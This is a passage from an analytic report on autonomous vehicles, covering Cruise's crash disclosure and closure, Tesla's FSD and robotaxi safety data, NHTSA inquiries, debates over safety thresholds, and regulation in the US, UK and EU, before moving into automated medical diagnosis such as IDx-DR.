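Cruise's staff were less certain. The Intercept reported in November 2023 that, according to internal documents, Cruise had too little data on how its cars behaved around small children, and its simulations could not rule out a car hitting a child. Cruise replied that the risk was very low and that its overall record was better than that of human drivers. Both accounts could be true, since a fleet may have fewer collisions than human drivers and still handle one kind of pedestrian badly. But the public heard about the overall record and was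 not told of the staff's doubts. Quinn Emanuel did not examine the safety of the cars, so its findings cannot establish how widely Cruise's leaders shared those doubts.

### Crash, disclosure or cost

GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the service. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016.

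The first ground in the DMV's order was that the cars were unsafe, which would have applied even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning. But Cruise might well have survived a suspension on that ground alone. It had updated the software and filed a recall by November, within weeks of losing its permits. California also let Waymo keep its city service after a car struck the child in Santa Monica, though her injuries were minor.

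Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging gave the DMV a second ground for the suspension, misrepresentation, which a software update could not fix. The failure also led to the criminal case and the departure of much of Cruise's management, and it helps explain why Cruise took so long to return. But Quinn Emanuel's description of the suspension as a "self-inflicted wound" is probably too simple, since the DMV listed the safety failure first.

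Cost is the most likely explanation for GM's final decision. Cruise had lost about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash. GM kept funding Cruise after it lost its permits, investing another $850 million in June 2024, and Cruise had resumed supervised driving in several cities by the time GM closed the business. Ford had already abandoned a similar project with its partner Argo AI without a crash of this kind.

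The cost was connected to the crash, though. Cruise went 14 months without driverless revenue while Waymo took the market, and the competition that GM cited had grown partly because Cruise was absent. Most likely, the failure to disclose turned a suspension into a long absence, and GM then decided that returning was not worth the cost. Nobody outside GM can be sure without a record of its deliberations.

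Uber first offered the public rides in its self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, with staff at the wheel, and it never ran a service without them. Cruise sent a car through San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat in late 2020 and began carrying the public that way in February 2022, in a service that lasted about 20 months. In late 2026 neither company operated driverless cars of its own, although Uber's app offered rides in other companies' robotaxis.

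## Tesla: from supervised driving to robotaxis

Tesla relies on its customers to supervise its driving software, whereas Uber paid an operator to watch each of its test cars. The software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads while the owner supervises, which makes it a Level 2 system despite its name. Tesla has used recordings from customers' cars to develop a taxi service in which nobody supervises from inside the vehicle.

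### What Musk promised

In 2014 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that people would be able to sleep in a self-driving car in five or six years. In December 2015 he promised complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself to Palo Alto and said in the caption that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Viewers saw the successful run but were not told how many others there had been. Reuters reported in January 2023 that Ashok Elluswamy, a senior Tesla engineer, had testified that the car followed a route mapped in advance, that drivers took over during practice runs, and that one car hit a fence while trying to park itself.

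| Date | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Owners will be able to summon a Tesla from across the country | About the start of 2018 | Tesla missed the date, and owners still had to supervise their cars in late 2026 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | Tesla missed the date. An owner reported a coast-to-coast trip without interventions at the end of 2025, supervising throughout |
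| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None in 2020, and about 1,300 in December 2026 |
| January 2022 | FSD will be safer than a human driver | End of 2022 | Owners still had to supervise it in late 2026 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | Driverless taxis in Texas in January 2026, none in California |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half of the US population | End of 2025 | Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area only, with staff in the cars |
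| January 2026 (Tesla executives) | Seven more cities | Mid-2026 | Five by late July. Phoenix and Las Vegas were still waiting in October |

Jacobs reports the targets for half the population and for seven more cities in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, and Kothari reports the latest fleet size, a crowd-sourced count, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Musk's dates for a first service have become more accurate, and driverless rides in Texas began only three weeks after his 2025 deadline. His forecasts of scale have remained far too high. Six years after the date he gave for a million robotaxis, Tesla had roughly one robotaxi for every 800 he had promised.

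### Customers as supervisors

Tesla's software is a neural network that turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers train it largely on recordings of driving instead of writing a rule for each situation. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. Musk argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and an artificial neural network should be enough, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so that each type of sensor can check the others.

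The two companies also worked toward driverless service in a different order. Waymo aimed for Level 4 in a small area and then enlarged the area. Tesla released Level 2 software for use almost everywhere and planned to improve it until it no longer needed human supervision.

Tesla's approach produces a lot of data. Owners had driven more than eight billion miles with FSD by February 2026, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026), a Finnish news report. They encounter rare situations that a few thousand taxis might take years to encounter, and they pay for the cars. Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need about ten billion miles of data. Tesla began driverless rides that month with about two billion miles less than that.

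Supervised miles are much more useful for training the software than for proving it can drive alone. Tesla says that owners using FSD in North America drive about five million miles between major collisions. But O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, notes that the company gives no injury rates and uses airbag deployments as a substitute. The collision figure also measures the software and the driver together. In July 2025, a crowd-sourced tracker cited by Fortune (2025) showed a critical disengagement, in which the driver had to take over, about every 340 miles. The two figures imply nearly 15,000 critical takeovers for each major collision. Volunteers who log their drives may not be typical of FSD users, and many of those takeovers would not have prevented a crash. Even so, the collision rate with a driver aboard is very weak evidence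 of the rate without one.

### Why people supervise a nearly reliable system badly

Those takeovers suggest that drivers catch most of FSD's errors while the errors are common. Experiments suggest that people become worse at catching errors when they have little reason to doubt the system.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught about 82% of the faults it missed when its reliability kept changing, but about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges missed very few faults, so the problem was mainly that attention drifted to other work.

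A driver can also look at a hazard and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then approached a stationary vehicle or a large rubbish bag and did not avoid it. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. The researchers had explained the system's limits and used reminders to keep the drivers' hands on the wheel, but some drivers still expected the car to respond. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not catch this failure.

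Better software can therefore fail to make the car safer. The crash rate is roughly the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the driver misses. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them. The car then crashes once in a million miles. If engineers cut the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in 100, the car still crashes once in a million miles. If the share the driver misses rises less than tenfold, supervised driving still becomes safer, but by less than the software improves.

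Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. The test-track drivers also had clear instructions. Musk himself weakened Tesla's warning in December 2025, when he wrote that the latest FSD would let drivers text in some traffic. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens* points out that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every state.

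### Taking the monitors out

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitor sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. Profit by Pakistan Today's *Tesla under review after robotaxi seen in wrong lane* (2025) reports that the service avoided bad weather and complex junctions and did not carry anyone under 18. Although Tesla aimed to drive everywhere, it started much as Waymo did, in a limited part of one city with staff aboard.

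By mid-January 2026 the service had reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and many news reports concluded that the robotaxis crashed four times as often. The difference is probably not due to chance, because at the human rate Tesla would have had three or four crashes. But Tesla's reports to NHTSA, like the raw counts of Waymo's crashes, include minor contact that human drivers often don't report. On the other hand, the monitors presumably prevented some crashes, which would make the robotaxis look safer than they are on their own.

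Tesla started carrying passengers without a monitor in some Austin cars that same month. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports that the company later removed monitors from most of its operations outside the Bay Area, where California's permit rules still require a person in the car. Driverless mileage then grew rapidly.

| Date in 2026 | Total driverless miles | Fleet |
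|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Tesla starts counting | – |
| Late July | 380,000 | – |
| 3–4 September | 1 million | 420 registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs |
| 18 October | 3.11 million | 739 in Texas |
| 2 December | 10 million "autonomous" miles | More than 1,300 in all cities |

The September fleet count comes from Texas records cited in *NHTSA, Tesla'nın Cybercab'leri için soruşturma başlattı*, a Turkish news report. Kothari notes that Tesla did not say whether the ten million miles include supervised driving. Driverless mileage had been tripling about every six weeks, so ten million by December would fit the trend, but some of that total could also be earlier monitored miles.

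On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering public rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. If the software proves unreliable, an engineer can return to the driver's seat of a Model Y, but a production Cybercab has no controls for a driver.

### Three million miles without an injury

In October 2026 Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report, covering 3.11 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October. Tesla claims there were no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* gives the mileage by city and Tesla's estimate of how human drivers would have done over the same distance. Tesla based the comparison on local police records and crash investigation data, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), a Russian news report.

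By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the robotaxis' injury crash rate is 3 / 3.11, or about 0.96 per million miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, or 2.9 per million miles. The upper bound is about a third of that, so it would still be below the true human rate even if Tesla's estimate were twice as high as it should be.

The table shows how likely a clean record would be at several other failure rates.

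| Failure rate used for comparison | Events expected in 3.11 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, Tesla's human estimate | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Airbag deployments, Tesla's human estimate | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrians or cyclists struck, Tesla's human estimate | Just over 0.5 | More than 50% |
| Injury crashes, Waymo's driverless rate | 2.1 | 12% |
| Serious injuries or deaths, Waymo's human benchmark | 0.7 | 52% |

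The injury and airbag results would be good evidence that the robotaxis did better than human drivers, provided Tesla counted crashes the same way for both. The record is too short to show anything about pedestrians, cyclists or serious injuries, or to show that Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 per million miles would have had about a one-in-eight chance of causing no injuries over the same distance.

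Dividing the miles by place or weather leaves even less evidence about each one. Austin accounts for 68% of the miles, while the three Florida cities together account for about 160,000. Tesla's cars drove only 113,000 miles in rain, so the upper bound on their injury crash rate in rain is 27 per million miles, about nine times the human estimate for all weather.

The cars' low speeds are another reason for caution. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, which the site says was written with AI and then edited, counts 43 robotaxi crash reports in NHTSA's data. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. Tesla limits its driverless rides to low-speed surface streets and parking lots. A fair comparison would use human driving on those same streets, and its result could not support any claim about freeways.

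The count of zero could also be incomplete. If Tesla defined injury more narrowly than its human benchmark does, the comparison would favour Tesla. Four uncounted injury crashes would be enough to make the difference from 9.1 statistically insignificant. Injuries can also be discovered late, and about two-thirds of these miles were driven in the last six and a half weeks of the period. Salkunrakentaja reports that Tesla earlier amended a crash report from its monitored service to add an injury that needed hospital treatment.

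Tesla excludes miles driven with monitors, which is reasonable in a report on driverless cars. It also excludes test Cybercabs that have a steering wheel and a driver. In September, two of these test cars were in crashes that caused minor injuries, and one of the crashes led to a hospital visit. The test cars drive on highways, where the taxis do not yet go, so their record might be a better guide to what happens when Tesla expands.

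Outsiders cannot learn much from those crashes, however, because Tesla withheld the written accounts of what happened. NHTSA allows this if a company calls the details confidential business information (Fortune, 2026), and Tesla also redacted many of its robotaxi reports in 2025. The public details of the first Cybercab crashes show why such accounts are useful. In September a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge in a parking lot, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb at up to 3 mph. Nobody was hurt, so the incident adds nothing to Tesla's injury count, even though the car had driven itself where people walk.

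### The federal inquiries

NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla are at very different stages, though news reports often call them all investigations. Some concern FSD supervised by owners, and others the robotaxis.

| Vehicles | Subject | Type of inquiry | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.88 million customer cars | Traffic violations with FSD engaged | Preliminary evaluation | 7 October 2025 |
| 3.2 million customer cars | FSD in poor visibility | Engineering analysis | 18 March 2026 |
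| One customer car | Fatal crash into a house in Katy, Texas | Special crash investigation | 22 June 2026 |
| About 1,000 robotaxis | Cybercab's compliance with vehicle standards | Audit query | 3 September 2026 |
| About 1,000 robotaxis | Speeding in school zones | Review of a defect petition | 9 October 2026 |

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a preliminary evaluation, which examines whether a safety defect may exist, over cars that ran red lights and committed other violations. By December the agency had 62 complaints. It is also asking whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond, and so whether they could supervise the system.

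The next stage is an engineering analysis, which NHTSA must complete before it can seek a recall. The visibility inquiry covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). FSD failed to detect that glare, dust or other conditions had impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The crashes suggest that the software can't always detect when its cameras are impaired, which a driverless car must do without help. Nine crashes across billions of miles do not prove that cameras are inadequate, especially since human eyes also struggle in glare.

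The special crash investigation concerns a Model 3 that hit a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he was using Tesla's automated driving feature, but its role, if any, was unclear, according to the Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). This death should not count against either FSD or the robotaxis before investigators establish what the car was doing.

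NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a request from a member of the public, backed by three videos, to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in school zones. The agency counts four reports and no crashes, and has not opened a preliminary evaluation or an engineering analysis of the complaint. It must decide by about 21 January 2027 whether to grant the petition, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). The estimate of 1,000 vehicles may reflect the number Tesla certified in Texas rather than the number that carry passengers each day.

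The Cybercab query is about compliance and does not allege misconduct. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla certified the Cybercab as compliant instead of seeking an exemption like the one Zoox received. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks how far Tesla based that certification on deciding that some standards do not apply to a car without controls. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Reuters that he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab complies, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. If NHTSA agrees, Tesla might need an exemption, and the exemption's limit of 2,500 vehicles a year would restrict its growth even if the cars drove perfectly.

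NHTSA also opened an audit query in August 2025 into why Tesla had filed crash reports late. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The query concerns Tesla's reporting rather than a particular vehicle, but it matters for any safety claim that depends on complete crash reports.

Tesla first showed a car driving itself in October 2016, on a chosen route with a person at the wheel. It first gave public rides without a monitor in January 2026, more than nine years later. By early December it was running driverless taxis on surface streets in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. The Cybercab was operating only in Austin and Dallas, and was due in Miami on 12 December. Tesla was also extending its Austin service to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. Owners of its other cars still had to supervise them.

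## How safe is safe enough: the threshold in argument and in law

Waymo, Cruise and Tesla each judged for themselves that their cars were safe enough to drive without a human driver, and regulators later challenged some of those judgements. The companies and regulators had no agreed safety threshold to refer to. Nidhi Kalra, co-author of *Driving to Safety*, had argued for a low threshold in 2017.

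### The case for releasing cars early

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves compared letting people buy driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce long-run deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

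*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind these results. The user enters assumptions about how quickly driverless cars spread, how safe they are at release, how fast they improve, and how travel and ordinary cars change over time. The model uses these assumptions, which it does not predict itself, to calculate yearly deaths with and without driverless cars.

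If travel doesn't change, driverless cars prevent roughly D × s × r deaths a year, where D is the number of yearly deaths without them, s is their share of all miles, and r is the fraction by which they cut the death rate. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. With that as D, cars that are 10% safer and cover 10% of the miles would save about 370 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of the miles would save about 26,600. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes long after release, and releasing the cars early helps mainly by making the larger savings arrive sooner.

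RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

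The early cars learn from the miles they drive, but they become nearly perfect only five years sooner than the late ones. Most of the difference in lives saved seems to come from starting sales 20 years earlier. The comparison therefore depends heavily on assuming that a strict rule would delay sales that long.

Waymo's record suggests that the delay could be much shorter. The company achieved its 82% reduction in injury crashes with a few thousand cars, all its own. But it gained much of that experience by driving with no one at the wheel, which a strict rule applied to the first car would have prevented. This favours a compromise in which regulators allow small fleets early and hold back mass use until those fleets have a good record. Kalra also thinks the answer probably lies between the two extremes.

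A 10% threshold is also impractical to verify before the cars are in mass use. By the method in *Driving to Safety*, a fleet would need to drive about 51 billion miles to show a 10% cut in deaths. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. It also discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company, and says this did not influence the report.

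### Objections to a low threshold

Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that a car with an average crash rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". To estimate how often careful people crash, Goodall used a study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers over 30 million miles. Drivers who were sober, rested, attentive and cautious accounted for 18.7% of the driving but 12.3% of the crashes, so their crash rate was about a third below the average. A car that was 10% safer than average would crash about 35% more often than these careful drivers.

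Drunk driving accounts for little of this gap. Excluding drunk driving lowers the average crash rate by only 0.5%, while excluding inattentive driving lowers it by a third. But the study included low-speed bumps that caused no damage, and alcohol probably matters much more in fatal crashes.

A defender of early release could reply that drunk and distracted people are on the road anyway, so deaths fall when a typical driver is replaced by a car that drives slightly better. This is a good answer for the country as a whole, but a careful driver would be less safe after switching.

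Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die on a city's roads each year. If driverless cars change those numbers to 60 and 30, total deaths fall by 10%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half, and the pedestrians did not choose the risk.

Waymo's figures show no such shift. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, cites the company's claim that its cars have 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers. Those figures can't be used to judge another company's cars. Cruise's internal doubts about its cars' safety around small children show why regulators should ask for separate results for each group of road users.

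Early release could also lead to more deaths if a terrible crash turned the public against driverless cars. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) lists overreaction to accidents among the obstacles to adoption, and Kalra accepts that a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life.

RAND's totals give a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be to reverse its conclusion. Suppose a backlash would end driverless cars before they saved anyone, and waiting would remove this risk entirely. Early release would save 1.1 million lives without a backlash, and late release would save about 580,000, so waiting would save more lives on average only if the chance of a backlash exceeded 47%. If the wait were shorter and late release saved 900,000 lives, that threshold would fall to about 18%. So far, the backlash has mostly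 affected individual companies. The driverless car programs at Uber and Cruise never recovered, but Waymo kept growing.

Others reject human drivers as the standard. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard and cites a researcher's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. This is a strong argument for investing in transit but a weaker one against driverless cars, because many trips have no good transit option, and without a safer driverless car, a human would drive them.

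### How safe people say the cars must be

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed a representative sample of Americans about riding with a company such as Uber. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, respondents gave a median answer of 66%. Goodall's careful drivers avoided only about a third of crashes, so many respondents probably overestimated how safely they drive. Those who rated their own driving more highly also required the car to be safer.

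Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, used a less direct method. They showed people in South Korea and China a range of death rates and asked whether each was acceptable. Some participants judged human-driven traffic and others judged self-driving traffic. For the same share of people to accept the risk, the self-driving death rate had to be about 5.5 times lower than the human-driven rate in South Korea and 4.7 times lower in China. Both figures amount to roughly 80% fewer deaths, which is close to RAND's stricter thresholds.

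But people tolerate far more risk than they call acceptable. Half of the South Korean participants would accept human-driven traffic only if it killed about an eighth as many people as it does. Many people also pay to ride in Waymos, although the company has not shown that its cars reduce deaths. Those passengers choose to take the risk, but other people on the street do not.

Waymo's injury rate is 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark, so on injuries it would meet the standard these participants set for deaths. A legislator would still find it hard to turn such preferences into a rule. In a survey Goodall describes, most people wanted a car as safe as the best 5% of drivers. Many drivers never crash, so a car held to the 99th percentile might not be allowed a single crash.

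### What the law requires

None of the main legal regimes sets a binding maximum crash rate. They differ in how much regulators check before launch and what they can do afterwards.

| | Before launch | After launch | Who is liable | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain (new system not yet in full use) | Vehicle approval, then a test of whether the car drives safely and legally | Safety data, an annual government report and independent investigations | The insurer pays victims first, and an authorised company is responsible for the driving | The government suspends or withdraws authorisation |
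| California | Staged testing and a safety case for the DMV, and a separate CPUC permit to carry passengers | Crash and mileage reports, and police notices of violations | Ordinary injury and product law decides | Either agency can suspend its own permit, and the DMV can also restrict operations |
| US federal government | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards | Crash reports and defect investigations | State law decides, but the manufacturer must fix defects | There is no driving permit to withdraw, but NHTSA can order a recall |
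| EU and UN type approval | An authority examines the safety case, the tests and the manufacturer's safety management | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports on them | National law decides, including EU rules on defective products | The authority withdraws approval or demands corrections |

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the problem of the average driver by requiring the government to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed ten principles for judging whether a car meets this standard. These include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, responding to emergency services and not disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

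The department considered a numerical target but left it out of the draft. It expected British trials to be too small to test whether a car met it, and collision statistics would be available only after the decision to authorise the car. Examiners would instead judge how the car behaves. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, using as its model a driver good enough to qualify for training as a driving examiner.

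Judging a car's behaviour can reveal problems that don't show up in its crash rate. An examiner could ask whether a careful driver would have passed the school in Santa Monica more slowly than the Waymo did. But the department assumes that cars which behave well in tests will have fewer crashes. A software update can also change a car's behaviour after the test, as Waymo's did with school buses. Monitoring after launch is therefore at least as important as the initial test.

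The new British system also makes it clearer who is responsible. When a car is driving itself, the person in the seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, and a company must ensure that the car continues to meet the standard. A 2018 law already lets victims claim from the insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not yet listed any vehicle as self-driving under the 2018 law.

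In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company's self-driving cars may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. A company can therefore be allowed to test an empty car but not to sell rides in it.

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted rules requiring manufacturers to test with a safety driver before they test without one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules require up to 500,000 test miles as well as safety cases. By the rule of three, 500,000 miles without an injury crash would still be consistent with a rate as high as six per million miles, well above Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. The test miles can expose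 a bad system, but they cannot show that a car is as safe as human drivers, so most of the evidence for that has to come from the safety case.

The rules also cover behaviour that crash rates don't measure. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* adds that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and that local officials can keep the cars out of an area during an emergency. Both measures might have reduced the disruption during San Francisco's power cut.

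There is no equivalent federal check on the software before launch. Self-certification does not provide one, because the traditional federal standards do not address automated driving systems (Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar, 2020). NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, but it must first find the defect. It receives crash reports, but no national rule requires companies to report mileage, as IIHS notes, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for most of them.

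Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would change this. The bill would require a safety case for each version of a driving system before sale, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. It would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel approved it 12 to 11 in February, but it had not advanced further by June.

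Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected to an earlier draft of the bill because companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely to NHTSA, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is a serious weakness, because a safety case that nobody outside the company reads adds little to the company's own assurance that the car is safe. The bill could also remove state checks before federal ones are ready, since NHTSA's parent department would have until September 2027 to issue the safety-case rule.

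A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers of heavy automated vehicles to certify that they meet a new safety standard. Holland & Knight (2026) report that a House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May. The bill would not cover most robotaxis, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*.

In type-approval systems, an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires these systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", which is almost the same standard as in the British Act. The Department for Transport expects it to take effect in early 2027. The forum also adopted a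 companion text for countries without type approval, such as the United States.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafts rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Authorities can therefore weigh evidence that no single test could capture, but two of them could reach different conclusions about the same car.

The EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially for small production runs. Approval allows a manufacturer to sell a model across the bloc, but member states can still regulate where and how such vehicles operate. The EU's revised product liability law, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software.

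### Permission for a car or for an operating domain

Suppose a driverless car has 80% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets but twice as many on freeways, and drives 90% of its miles in the city. If the human crash rate is the same on both kinds of road, the car's overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38 of the human rate, or 62% lower. A regulator who judged the car by that average might approve it for freeways too, while one who judged each operating domain separately would approve it only for city streets.

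Separate permissions also make it easier to respond when something goes wrong. A regulator who can only approve a vehicle or ban it entirely may hesitate to act against a car that is probably preventing injuries elsewhere. The DMV took away all of Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, but in November 2026 it banned Waymo only from freeways, and the city service continued. The DMV's new rules let it restrict a company by location, speed, weather or fleet size.

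Granting permission one domain at a time increases the amount of evidence required, because each domain needs its own. If a regulator divides driving into ten combinations of road and weather and demands the same statistical proof for each, the company needs about ten times as many incident-free miles. Regulators can let evidence from one domain count towards another, but they then have to judge how similar the two are.

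Limits on where a car may drive are useful only if the car stays within them, and Waymo's cars have not always done so. The ninth British principle requires cars to recognise their limits and to have a plan for when they might exceed them.

A driving licence allows people to drive in far more conditions than the test covers, just as medical and legal licences allow far more kinds of work than the exams cover. Someone who passes the driving test on a dry afternoon is allowed to drive on an icy road the next night, because people can usually adapt what they have learned. Regulators have less reason to assume this of driverless cars, since Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes despite their long record on city streets.

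## Medicine: automated diagnosis and prescription renewal

Doctors are licensed to do many tasks, but the best-known forecast about automated medicine treated one of them as a whole job. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

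The ten years ended in November 2026, and by the latest counts radiologists were in greater demand than when he spoke. In September 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American radiology programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists found that demand for CT and MRI scans rose by 8% in 2024, while the number of radiologists rose by less than 5%.

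Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his claim about reading scans, since software now matches specialists at some narrow kinds of reading, but not of his advice about training, which concerned the whole job. Radiologists also choose scans, carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and Mousa cites a study in which they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, the same radiologists could handle about 56% more scans. Scan volume growing at 8% a year would use up that gain in about six years.

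### IDx-DR: a result that no doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the retina, so patients need regular eye checks, which many skip. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for this damage without a clinician reading the images. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in 12 months.

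Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, published the main trial with colleagues in npj Digital Medicine in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten primary care sites. Existing clinic staff with a few hours' training took the photographs. Professional photographers then took more detailed images, which an independent reading centre graded to establish who had the disease. The team had decided in advance that sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the software detects, had to exceed 85%, and that specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, had to exceed 82.5%.

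| 819 patients with complete results | Software refers | Software clears |
|---|---|---|
| 198 with more than mild disease | 173 | 25 |
| 621 without it | 65 | 556 |

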